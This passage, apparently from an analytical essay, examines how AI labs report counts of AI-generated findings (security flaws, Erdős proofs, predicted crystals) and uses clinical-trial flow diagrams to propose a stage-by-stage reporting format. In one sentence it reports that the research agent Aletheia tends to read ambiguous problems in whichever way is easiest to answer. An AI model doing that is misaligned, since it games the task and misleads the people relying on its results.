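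The 0.45 percent also needs a comparison. VulnCheck could calculate what share of other CVEs attackers had exploited, matching them for severity, type of software and time since publication. Even then, two exploited CVEs are too few for a firm conclusion. If the 442 were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.05 to 1.6 percent. A lower rate than in the comparison group could mean either that the flaws were less dangerous or that defenders had responded faster. Data on how many users had installed the patch would help to distinguish between these explanations. If most users were still running the old version and attackers had ignored the flaw for months, it was probably of little use to them.

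Nobody can observe attacks that didn't happen. Anthropic's May update gives an amount for only one prevented loss, a fraudulent wire transfer of $1.5 million that the model helped a partner bank stop. The fraudster had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls, so the case is not evidence about the value of finding bugs in code.

An estimate of the harm prevented has to start with the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw before somebody else fixed it. If nobody else would have noticed the flaw, fixing it prevented no attacks. If many people were about to find it, the fix may have been urgent, but another researcher might also have reported it within weeks. Anthropic says it shortened the deadlines because rediscovery is rising, so it could publish the share of its reported findings that somebody else reported independently within 90 days.

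## Flow diagrams from clinical trials

Medical researchers had a similar problem with patients who started a study but were missing from its results. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance and compare how the groups fare. Some patients leave before the end, and a report that covers only those who stayed can make a useless drug look effective.

Suppose researchers give 100 patients a drug and 100 a placebo. The drug makes 20 people so ill that they stop coming to appointments, and 5 people leave the placebo group. Among those who stay, 48 of 80 recover on the drug (60 percent) and 48 of 95 on the placebo (51 percent). But if none of the 20 recovered, the recovery rate for all 100 patients given the drug was 48 percent, no better than the placebo's. Readers who see only the two percentages can't tell that anyone left.

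Patients who drop out are rarely typical of the whole group. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, notes that they may have left because their illness flared up or the treatment harmed them. It asks researchers to distinguish these patients from those the researchers removed, such as for not following the treatment plan. The usual safeguard is an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever treatment they took. To check whether researchers did this, readers need to know how many patients they assigned to each group and how many they analysed.

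### The CONSORT diagram

CONSORT, short for Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, is a guideline that lists what a trial report should contain. A group of researchers and journal editors published the first version in 1996 and revised it in 2001 and 2010. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, set out the current version, which has a 30-item checklist and a flow diagram. The table shows the diagram's boxes, filled in for the invented trial:

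| Stage | Box | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Assessed for eligibility | 500 |
| | Excluded, with reasons | 300 (210 did not meet the criteria, 70 declined, 20 had other reasons) |
| | Randomised | 200 |
| Allocation | Allocated to each group | 100 drug, 100 placebo |
| | Did not receive the treatment, with reasons | 4 drug, 2 placebo |
| Follow-up | Lost to follow-up, with reasons | 20 drug, 5 placebo |
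| | Stopped the treatment early, with reasons | 6 drug, 3 placebo |
| Analysis | Analysed | 80 drug, 95 placebo |
| | Excluded from the analysis, with reasons | 20 drug, 5 placebo |

The numbers at each stage must add up to the number at the stage before. The 500 people assessed are the 300 excluded plus the 200 randomised, and the 100 in the drug group are the 80 analysed plus the 20 left out. If the researchers had lost track of three patients, one of these sums would be three short.

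Some boxes do not reduce the patient count. The four patients who never took the drug and the six who stopped early are still among the 80, because the researchers know what happened to them.

Researchers don't always know how many people they assessed, and the guideline treats that number as less important than the later ones. It shows whether the patients in the trial resemble those doctors normally see, but it doesn't affect whether the comparison between the groups was fair.

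### Do the diagrams help?

*Value of Flow Diagrams in Reports of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Egger, Jüni and Bartlett, 2001) examined 270 reports that five major journals published in 1998. About half (139) had a flow diagram, but the share ranged from 8 percent in *The New England Journal of Medicine* to 94 percent in *The Lancet*. The study used this difference to find out whether reports with a diagram were more complete.

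Reports with and without a diagram differed most in whether they gave the number of patients lost to follow-up. The odds of giving that number were 5.5 times as high for reports with a diagram, and 5.0 times as high after adjusting for the journal. For the number of people assessed for eligibility, the adjusted odds ratio was 1.9, and its confidence interval included 1, meaning no difference.

Some of this association is automatic, because a number counted as reported even if it appeared only in the diagram. Diagrams are also meant to improve reporting, since an author who notices an empty box is reminded to find the number. But authors who keep careful records may also be more likely to draw a diagram, and a survey of published reports can't separate that from the effect of the diagram itself.

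Egger and colleagues also found that the 1996 template was flawed because it had no box for the number of patients analysed. Only 23 percent of the diagrams gave that number, so they helped to design the 2001 version, which added the box. Including a box doesn't guarantee that the number will be reported, though. The 1996 template had a box for the number of patients who received the treatment as allocated, but only 53 percent of the diagrams gave that number.

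A broader test compares reports in journals that endorse CONSORT with reports in journals that do not. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarised a Cochrane systematic review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Reports in endorsing journals did better on 25 of 27 measures of completeness, but only five of the differences were statistically significant at the reviewers' chosen 1 percent level. For example, reports in endorsing journals were 81 percent more likely to describe adequately how the researchers hid the next treatment assignment from the staff enrolling patients.

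The description of participant flow, the measure closest to the diagram, was not among the five, although it was one of the two measures with the most evaluations. The review therefore supports CONSORT as a whole better than it supports the diagram. None of the evaluations was an experiment, so stricter editors at the journals that endorse CONSORT may explain the better reporting. But a journal counted as endorsing CONSORT even if it only recommended the guideline to authors, which could have hidden a larger benefit from enforcing it. Four of the review's five authors disclosed that they had either led CONSORT or worked for it.

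Hopewell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove a causal effect from this evidence. But they present the 25 of 27 result next to the total of 16,604 trials, although only 29 of the evaluations compared endorsing journals with others. They also don't mention that most of the differences were not statistically significant.

### What authors still leave out

Published flow diagrams are often incomplete. *Reporting of participant flow diagrams in published reports of randomized trials* (2011) found a diagram in 263 of 469 reports, including 62 percent of reports in endorsing journals and 29 percent of reports in other journals. Of the 236 diagrams examined in detail, 67 percent gave the number lost to follow-up, 54 percent the number analysed, and 40 percent the number who had received the treatment. The share giving the number analysed was more than twice what Egger and colleagues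 had found before the template had a box for it, though the two studies covered different journals.

*A review of reporting of participant recruitment and retention in RCTs* covered 133 trials in six major journals. Of the trial reports, 48 percent had a complete flow diagram and 31 percent had a partial one. The partial diagrams most often lacked the numbers from before randomisation, such as how many people had refused to take part.

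More recent studies still find gaps. *CONSORT statement adherence and risk of bias in randomized controlled trials* (2024) found that 47 percent of trials on treating deep tooth decay had no flow chart. Shaikh, Lyle and colleagues (2024), in *Eligible Infants Included in Neonatal Clinical Trials and Reasons for Noninclusion*, reviewed 120 American trials in newborns. Of these, 77 percent had a diagram, but only 55 percent fully accounted for the infants from screening to analysis.

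Shaikh and colleagues also showed why the reasons matter. In the 91 trials that gave the number of eligible infants, only 44 percent of 26,854 infants contributed to the results. Parents had declined for 30 percent, and researchers had never approached the families of another 9 percent. A hospital could approach more families by having research staff work at weekends, but that would do little about parents who refuse. The reviewers' own categories added up to 23 infants too many, and they reported this under their diagram.

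For a longer view, Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, check 21,041 trial reports against the 2010 checklist. The average share of items reported rose from 27 percent in 1966–1990 to 57 percent in 2010–2024. CONSORT may have contributed, but other research standards changed over those decades too, and more than two fifths of the items were still missing at the end. (The paper's article counts for its four periods add up to 18,952, so 2,089 articles are missing from the breakdown.)

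The percentages depend heavily on which model does the scoring. In *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (2026), ChatGPT-4o gave 20 trials an average score of 81 percent, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 64 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them 55 percent. The upward trend is probably more reliable than the percentages themselves, because Srinivasan and colleagues used one model for every period.

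A lab that adopts a flow diagram should therefore expect some benefit, but publishing a template may not be enough. If the lab leaves the box for unreviewed findings blank, readers should be able to see that.

### STARD, the diagram for diagnostic tests

An AI scan of software resembles a diagnostic test more than a drug trial, because Claude picks out suspected flaws and a security firm then checks some of them. Medicine has a separate guideline for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy), which first appeared in 2003. The update, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), now calls for a flow diagram in every report.

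The STARD diagram follows patients from eligibility to the test under study (the index test), then splits them by whether their result was positive, negative or inconclusive. Each branch shows how many patients went on to the reference standard (such as a biopsy), how many did not and why, and how many turned out to be ill. A reader can see whether doctors checked most of the positive results and few of the negative ones, the pattern that causes partial verification bias.

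The order of the splits determines which rates a reader can calculate. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* explains that a chart that first separates patients by disease shows sensitivity, or recall. A chart that first separates them by test result shows predictive values, including positive predictive value, or precision. Only the second order works for Claude's findings, because nobody knows how many real flaws the code contains.

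Anthropic's May figures fit this layout well. The 6,202 findings that Claude rated high or critical correspond to the positive results, and the 4,450 that reviewers had not reached correspond to the patients who never had the reference check.

STARD's checklist also includes several details that matter for an AI scan. Authors should state whether the people applying the reference standard already knew the test result, and how they handled inconclusive and missing results. They should also cross-tabulate the test results against the reference standard. Anthropic's cross-table of severity ratings partly meets the last requirement, but it has no column for findings that firms rejected.

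Researchers have been slow to follow STARD. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evidence that reports covered an average of only 1.4 more items after the original 25-item checklist came out. *Reporting of test comparisons in diagnostic accuracy studies* found flow diagrams in only 16 of 100 studies, and seven of those diagrams left out the tests that the studies were comparing.

### The November counts as a flow diagram

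The next table arranges the counts from Anthropic's dashboard of 2 November 2026 in this way. The rows in each group add up to the number on the left. The last column marks breakdowns that a complete diagram would include but Anthropic has not published.

| Starting group | What happened | Findings | Missing boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37,966 candidates | A firm reviewed them | 6,376 | None |
| | Anthropic reported them directly | 3,225 | None |
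| | Neither | 28,365 | Waiting for review; repeats of other candidates; set aside |
| 6,376 reviewed | The firm confirmed them | 6,009 | New flaws; already reported by others; "won't fix" |
| | The firm did not confirm them | 367 | False alarms; unresolved |
| 6,009 confirmed | Anthropic reported them | 1,862 | None |
| | Not reported | 4,147 | Waiting for a report; already reported by others; set aside |
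| Reports later removed from the totals | Duplicate or withdrawn | No figure | Both numbers, for each route |
| 5,087 reported by either route | The maintainer replied | 3,635 | Accepted; rejected; undecided; all for each route |
| | No reply recorded | 1,452 | The same two routes |
| The same 5,087 | The maintainer released a fix | 629 | Fixes for each route |
| | No known fix | 4,458 | Still open; closed without a fix |

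The 28,365 findings that were neither reviewed nor reported are three quarters of all candidates. This count assumes that firms reviewed none of the directly reported findings and that every direct report came from the list of candidates. If firms did review some of them, the count would be higher, up to 31,590. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the number of findings that were both reviewed and directly reported, even if it is zero.

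The 4,147 confirmed but unreported findings are harder to explain. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step", but these findings have already passed it. The firms also write the reports, so perhaps the writing is slow. Anthropic also says in its glossary that it contacts maintainers according to the severity of the findings and the number of reports they already have. The 4,147 may therefore be mostly minor bugs, or bugs in projects whose maintainers are overloaded.

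In May this box held 1,259 findings. By November it had grown by almost 2,900, while the number of direct reports had grown by about 2,100. Anthropic was sending out many findings that no firm had checked while thousands of confirmed ones waited. There may be a good reason for this, since some maintainers asked for unreviewed findings and others asked Anthropic to slow down. But the dashboard's chart puts the two routes in separate boxes and has no box for the confirmed findings still waiting, so a reader has to subtract to find how many there are.

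The ledger doesn't account for all of the 4,147 confirmed findings. Anthropic uses it to list findings that it has reported or plans to report, but only 193 active entries still await a first report. Even if the 4,147 included all 193 of these and all 2,073 duplicate and withdrawn entries, at least 1,881 confirmed findings would have no entry. Anthropic may intend to add them later, or it may have decided not to report them.

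The row for removed reports comes from a CONSORT rule. If researchers discover after randomisation that a patient was never eligible, they may leave the patient out of the analysis but must show the exclusion in the diagram with the exact reason. Anthropic has not published the number of reports it removed from its November totals, so nobody can reconcile them with October's. A complete diagram would start with every report sent, subtract duplicates and withdrawals, and end at 5,087.

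### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a clinical trial, Anthropic's scan has no control group. In a trial, researchers can compare recovery and dropout rates between the drug and placebo groups. The scan's diagram shows what happened to Claude's findings, but not how many of the same bugs a fuzzer or a human auditor would have found. Finding that out would take a separate study in which different methods searched the same code.

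STARD doesn't require a control group, but it does call for negative test results. A complete STARD diagram for the scan would have a branch for code that Claude examined and did not flag, showing how many flaws a reference check found there. That branch is missing, and an open-ended search can't fill it in because it has no fixed list of items.

Trials also stop enrolling patients before the final analysis, whereas Claude keeps adding candidates. A candidate that arrived on 1 November could hardly have gone through review, disclosure and patching by the next day. The "neither" box therefore mixes findings that Anthropic has rejected or forgotten with findings that are new. Under CONSORT, trial reports should give the dates of recruitment and follow-up, though many omit these too. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a review of 132 cancer reports, of which 79 percent gave the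 dates when patients entered and only 24 percent gave the date when follow-up ended.

A separate diagram for each month's candidates would partly solve this, as monthly groups do for patch rates. Each diagram would still need a "pending" box at every stage, which the diagram for a finished trial doesn't.

In a trial, patients split into groups and stay in them until the analysis, so the diagram has one column for each group all the way down. Anthropic's findings split into reviewed and direct reports, but the dashboard combines the two in its counts of replies and patches. Depending on how the 629 patches divide between them, maintainers could have fixed anywhere from 0 to 34 percent of the reviewed reports and from 0 to 20 percent of the direct ones.

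Keeping the columns separate to the bottom would show the true split, but it would not fairly test whether human review leads to more fixes. Trials assign patients to groups at random, while Anthropic's routes depend partly on what maintainers requested. A maintainer who asks for unreviewed findings probably has more time to handle them, so direct reports could have a higher patch rate even if their quality were lower.

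## The same stages in mathematics and materials science

AI companies also announce mathematical proofs and new materials in large numbers, and these findings go through similar stages. A model generates a candidate proof or material, people or machines check whether it is right, and experts then work out whether it is new and important. Novelty matters much more to these claims than in security, where a duplicate report still describes a real bug.

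### Gemini and 700 Erdős problems

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who posed many hundreds of problems. Another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, runs a website that lists each one as open or solved. In December 2025 Google DeepMind took the 700 problems then listed as open and gave them to Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, published a count for almost every stage:

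| Stage | Count | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | Bloom's site listed them as open |
| Answers that passed the AI checker | 212 | Aletheia |
| Answers clear enough to grade | 200 | Mathematicians |
| Technically correct | 63 | Mathematicians |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 | Specialists |
| Apparently new | 5, later 4 | Specialists, after searching the literature |

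Aletheia has one component that writes a solution, one that checks it for errors, and one that revises it. These steps repeat until the checker approves the solution or the attempts run out. Mathematicians, mostly not specialists in the relevant area, then quickly narrowed the approved answers to 27 for specialists to examine. They must therefore have set aside at least 36 of the 63 technically correct answers. The team accepted less reliable judgments in this first pass to save time, so the 137 answers marked as fundamentally flawed may include a few good ones.

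The AI checker's precision was 31.5 percent when any valid proof counted as a success, 6.5 percent when the proof had to answer the intended question, and 2 percent when it also had to be new.

Fifty answers were valid proofs of the wrong statement. Often Aletheia had misread a technical term, because nobody had given it the definitions on Bloom's site. In other cases the site or Erdős himself had written the problem down incorrectly, which made the problem too easy. In a companion paper from March, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) add that Aletheia tends to interpret an ambiguous question in whichever way makes it easiest to answer.

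The January paper attributes eight of the 13 remaining results to "identification of previous solutions in the existing literature", but that describes only five of them. For the other three, Aletheia produced its own proof, and people later found that a solution had already been published. By March a fourth result had moved into this group, which reduced the number of new solutions from five to four. The team had earlier counted nine new solutions.

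Those reductions came from sorting out the literature, not from mistakes in the proofs. Feng, Trinh and colleagues found that the longest and hardest step was checking whether a solution already existed and whether it addressed the intended problem. One answer turned up in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem. Because a search can't prove that a result is new, the team calls its classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty".

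*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, explains why 13 out of 700, or 1.9 percent, is not a success rate for proofs. The 13 include existing solutions that Aletheia only located. The 700 problems were counted as open based on the website's labels, but at least nine of them already had a published solution.

The rates are also out of date. Aletheia ran on a November 2025 model, and its developers had a much stronger one by January. In May, Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reported two more significant results within a month, including OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's planar unit distance conjecture.

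### Ten "unsolved" problems in October 2025

Two months before DeepMind's run, an OpenAI executive wrongly took the website's "open" label to mean that no one had solved the problems. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at the company, wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open" and had found significant partial progress on 11 others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

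Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems. Weil deleted his post. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), which described the work the next month, explains that "open" on the site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and not found one.

The same account suggests that the second number was also imprecise. It lists ten other problems for which GPT-5 found partial progress in the literature, and an eleventh for which GPT-5 corrected a misprint in the problem's statement. That correction appears to have been counted as "progress".

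Finding the papers was useful because Bloom, who maintains the list, hadn't known about them. It changed the status of ten entries on the list but didn't add a theorem to mathematics. Some critics were too dismissive of this work. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

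Expert graders sometimes disagree about whether a proof is correct. In First Proof, a set of ten research questions that mathematicians wrote to test AI systems, five of the seven experts who examined one of Aletheia's answers accepted it. Lean, a proof assistant, avoids such disagreements. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules.

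In November 2026 a startup called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a Lean-certified proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a problem about quantum computing that had been open for more than 15 years. PSI's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The theorem concerns polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose values stay between 0 and 1. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

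f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a variable is the average squared change in f when that variable flips. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. The theorem guarantees that, however many variables there are, some variable has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance of f and d is its degree.

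The last condition is essential because the theorem would be easy if the bound could depend on n. The influences of all n variables add up to at least 4v, so one of them must be at least 4v/n. If the formal statement had accidentally let the bound depend on n, Lean would still have certified the theorem. A person therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended one.

This is manageable for a famous conjecture, because researchers agreed on the wording long ago. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) gives two reasons for trusting the proof of the conjecture he helped pose: Lean has certified it, and human experts have read and understood it.

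The intended statement is much less certain for many Erdős problems. Aletheia correctly solved problem 75 as stated on the website, which had copied it accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. But Erdős had made a mistake in that paper, apparently by leaving out a limit on the size of the required graph (a network of points and lines). A valid Lean proof of the listed version would still have answered the wrong question. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), problem 728 was so vague on the site that people had to work out what Erdős meant before they could say whether an AI system had solved it.

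Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show that the result is new either. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system that writes proofs in Lean, solved problem 397 with the same counterexample that Aletheia had found. The problem later turned out to be nearly identical to one given to high school students in the 2012 test that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

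The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture raised no such doubts. Several researchers had built their work around the conjecture, so they had already agreed that it was important and would almost certainly have noticed an earlier proof. But a computer scientist overstated the result when he told his 137,000 followers on X that it meant "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". The proof rules out exponential quantum speedups only for yes-or-no questions about random inputs, where Aaronson had predicted there were none. It doesn't affect the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers, which depends on a repeating pattern in its input.

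Correct proofs can also accumulate faster than people can read them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a Lean-certified proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Aaronson (2026) noted the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that only some of the results had Lean certificates and that apparently almost no human had understood any of the proofs yet. OpenAI should therefore report, alongside the total, how many proofs Lean has accepted and how many proofs people have understood.

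### GNoME's crystals

Materials science has no equivalent of Lean, because somebody has to make a predicted material and measure it to check the prediction. Predictions can far outnumber the materials that laboratories have made. GNoME, an AI system that Google DeepMind announced in November 2023, proposed about 2.2 million crystal structures. Google DeepMind (2023) predicted that 380,000 of them were stable, and reported that outside laboratories had independently made 736.

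"Stable" here means roughly that, according to a calculation, the atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other known compounds. A crystal can pass this test and still be impossible to make with existing methods.

The 736 are 0.2 percent of the 380,000, but that isn't GNoME's success rate, because the laboratories were doing their own research, not testing its list, and nobody counted the attempts that failed. The 736 also weren't a random sample, since chemists choose materials that interest them and that they think they can make. The independent results are good evidence that GNoME was right about those structures, but weak evidence about the rest. They also show that other people had made these materials without GNoME's help.

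### How many new materials did the A-Lab make?

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, mixes and heats powders, then measures how each product scatters X-rays. Software compares the pattern with the one expected for the target material. According to Chemistry World, the A-Lab's team reported that in 17 days it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted, a success rate of 71 percent. The team published the results in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023).

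The A-Lab's count of 41 combined the claim that the powders contained the intended compounds with the claim that the compounds were new. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, by Leeman, Liu and colleagues, used the work as an example of the pitfalls of materials discovery and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. (The paper put the number of claimed materials at 43.)

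Disorder is a common pitfall. A computer model usually gives each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in many real materials two elements share the same positions at random. The model's ordered version can then look like a new compound even though chemists have known the disordered one for decades. Because the two can have very similar X-ray patterns, software may also report that the robots made the ordered version when they made the disordered one.

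VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reported that Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, defended the results but conceded that "a human can perform a higher-quality" analysis of the X-ray data. He said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

In 2026 the journal *Nature* published a correction. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, report that they had reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand:

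| Group | Compounds |
|---|---|
| Originally reported as made | 41 |
| Removed because it was in the training data | 1 |
| Confirmed by the team's manual analysis | 36 |
| Inconclusive from X-ray data alone | 4 |
| New to science | No figure |

If the removed compound also comes off the list of targets, the success rate falls from 71 percent to 63 percent (36 of 57). This modest change suggests that the software usually identified its products correctly. The A-Lab's own team made these judgments, but outside reviewers assessed the new analysis.

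The team conceded much more on novelty. It explained that "novel" had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science", and changed "novel materials" in the paper's title to "inorganic materials". It didn't say in the correction how many of the 36 materials had never been made before. The critics say none had, so 36 is a count of successful syntheses and should not be quoted as a number of discoveries.

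### Importance, effect and the hardest check

The three fields have similar stages, but the difficult checks come at different points:

| | Software security | Mathematics | Materials science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | A suspected flaw | A proposed proof | A predicted crystal |
| Check that it is real | Someone reproduces the flaw | Mathematicians or Lean check the proof | A laboratory makes and identifies the material |
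| Counterpart of severity | The damage an attacker could do | The significance of the theorem | The usefulness of the material's properties |
| Real-world effect | Users install a fix that stops an attack | Researchers understand the result and build on it | Someone uses the material in a product |
| Hardest to check | Whether the fix prevented any harm | Whether the result is new and answers the intended question | Whether the sample is the intended material, and whether it is new |

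For mathematics, Feng, Trinh and colleagues propose a scale of significance from Level 0 (negligible novelty) to Level 4 (landmark breakthrough), with a separate scale for how much of the work the AI did. They rate three of Aletheia's four new Erdős solutions at Level 0 and the fourth, to problem 1051, at Level 1. None of their AI-assisted results reached Level 3 or 4. These low ratings are more believable than high ones would have been, because a lab that rates its own results has a reason to be generous.

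A Level 1 result can still have an effect. Mathematicians working with Aletheia and another Gemini system generalised the solution to problem 1051 and turned it into a research paper. Neither GNoME's count nor the A-Lab's includes anything comparable. GNoME counts stable materials, but stability doesn't show that a material is useful, and the A-Lab's count records only that a powder was made.

As Lean takes over proof checking, mathematicians will have to spend a larger share of their effort checking statements, searching earlier literature and judging importance. Chemists can't hand over the first check so easily, because the same X-ray pattern may fit more than one explanation. In both fields, a lab can avoid overstating novelty by describing its search instead of declaring a result new. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* does this by stating that nobody had found an earlier solution "as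 of the date of this writing". Readers then know that the claim could change, as DeepMind's count of new solutions did within weeks.

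## A reporting format for labs

A lab could prevent many misreadings of its counts by publishing one table with a row for each stage and the same eight entries in every row. The format below combines elements of medical guidelines, bug bounties, the labs' own pages, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities. Nobody has tested the combined format.

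| Column | What the lab enters | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Count | How many items reached the stage | Anthropic's dashboard |
| Unit | What one item is, such as a crash, a root cause, a report or a CVE | Mozilla's breakdown of its Firefox bugs |
| Source stage | The row or rows that the items came from | CONSORT's flow diagram |
| Assessor | Who decided: the model, a hired firm or the maintainer | Anthropic's dashboard; the questions about graders in McCaslin and colleagues |
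| Selection rule | How the lab chose which items to send to this stage | STARD, and research on partial verification |
| Excluded, with reasons | How many items dropped out here, for each reason | CONSORT |
| Pending | How many items still await a decision | HackerOne's report states |
| Date | The day of the count, and the model versions it covers | CONSORT's dates; the model versions in McCaslin and colleagues |

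In each row, the count, the exclusions and the pending items should add up to the count of the source stage, as CONSORT requires for patients. If the lab doesn't know a number, it should write "unknown". Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2026), a public list of bugs the team has reported, has a column for the earliest date a user's device is known to have had the fix. On 3 November the entry was "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 closed reports. Including these entries is more useful than leaving the column out, because they show readers that even a well-funded team usually can't tell when its work starts to protect anyone.

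People often quote a sentence without the table next to it, so the format also needs four rules for prose:

1. Name the stage in the same sentence as the number.
2. Call an item a candidate until a person has checked it.
3. Mark a projection as a projection, and give its assumption and range.
4. Never divide by a stage that the items did not come from.

When a number and its context are in the same sentence, people may quote both. In May, Coopersmith pasted the dashboard's opening sentences into his message to the mailing list, so readers saw the date and the number of projects along with the 1,596 "disclosed" vulnerabilities. He still had to explain what "disclosed" meant, so each stage needs a name that outsiders understand, such as "reported to maintainers".

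Automatic checks complicate the rule about "candidate", a term from Anthropic's glossary. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), the Chrome team now has a system that tries to reproduce each reported bug before a developer sees it. A lab could give such a check its own row, "reproduced automatically", and still call the items candidates, since a program can reproduce behaviour that the maintainer doesn't consider a flaw. Mathematics needs an exception, because a proof that Lean has accepted is more than a candidate, even if a person still has to check the theorem's wording.

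For projections, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report uncertainty and to state what would prove a conclusion wrong. For example, a lab could write that it will lower its estimate if reviewers rate fewer than half of the next 1,000 findings as severe.

The rule about division is the easiest to break by accident. Dividing November's 5,087 reports by the 6,009 confirmed findings gives 85 percent, which looks like the share of confirmed findings that Anthropic has reported. The true share is 31 percent (1,862 of 6,009), because the other 3,225 reports never went through a firm. Readers could see this from the source-stage column. Dividing by a much earlier stage is acceptable if the sentence names both stages and gives the number of items still waiting between them.

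### Rewriting the May 2026 claim

Anthropic opened its May update by announcing that it and its partners had found "more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities". Further down, it gave detailed counts for its own open-source scan. Here are those counts in the proposed format, all for 22 May 2026 and for findings rated high or critical:

| Stage | Count | Unit | Source stage | Assessor | Selection rule | Excluded | Pending |
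|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 6,202 | Crash or hypothesis | Scan of over 1,000 projects | Claude | Claude's rating | 16,817 rated lower | None |
| Reviewed | 1,752 | Candidate | Candidates | Six firms, and Anthropic for a few | Not published | Not published | Up to 4,450 |
| Confirmed real | 1,587 | Bug | Reviewed | The same reviewers | All reviewed | 165, reasons not published | Not published |
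| Confirmed high or critical | 1,094 | Bug | Confirmed real | The same reviewers | All confirmed | 493 rated lower | None |
| Reported after review | About 355 | Report | Confirmed high or critical | Firm or maintainer | Not published | Not published | 827 |
| Reported directly | 175 | Report | Candidates | Claude | Maintainer's request | Not published | Not published |
| Patched | 75 | Report | Both kinds of report | Maintainer | All reported | Not published | Up to 455 |

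Filling in the table exposes a mismatch that is hard to notice in the original text. The roughly 355 findings reported after review and the 827 waiting to be reported add up to 1,182, but the stage they are supposed to come from has only 1,094, so at least 88 must have come from somewhere else.

Some may be findings that Claude rated medium or low and a reviewer moved up. But reviewers had confirmed only about 139 findings with those ratings by then, and would have had to move up 63 percent of them to account for all of the difference. In the November comparison of ratings, firms moved up 38 of 438, or 9 percent. More likely, Anthropic relied on Claude's rating for some confirmed findings, or on a maintainer's rating that was higher than the firm's. Either would be legitimate, but Anthropic would have had to explain it to complete the table.

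Anthropic's opening sentence has 32 words. A version that follows the four rules has 122:

> By 22 May 2026, our partners had told us of more than 10,000 high or critical findings in their own software. Our figures do not show how many of those a person has checked. Separately, we scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and Claude rated 6,202 candidates high or critical. Reviewers have checked 1,752 of these, not chosen at random, and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical. If reviewers confirm the other 4,450 at the same rate, the total will be nearly 3,900. This is a projection, and the true figure could be from 1,094 to 5,544. We have reported about 530 high or critical findings to maintainers, 175 of them on Claude's rating alone. Maintainers have patched 75.

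The rewrite is almost four times as long and much less exciting. Most of its facts were already in Anthropic's update, so the company would mainly have had to move them to the top.

A lab can keep the opening short if it reports a smaller number: "By 22 May 2026, human reviewers had confirmed 1,094 high or critical vulnerabilities that Claude found in open-source software." That sentence is 19 words long, but its number is about a ninth of ten thousand, and it leaves out the partners' work.

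A less forceful headline could do some harm, because Anthropic was urging companies to patch faster. Disclosures lag behind what the models can do, so a headline of 1,094 could make the danger look smaller than it was. The longer version deals with this by keeping the projection. Without it, the short version would need a second sentence about the 4,450 findings still to be reviewed.

### What the labs publish now

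Anthropic's dashboard comes closest to the format. The main things missing from it are the reasons for exclusions and an explanation of how Anthropic chooses candidates within a severity level.

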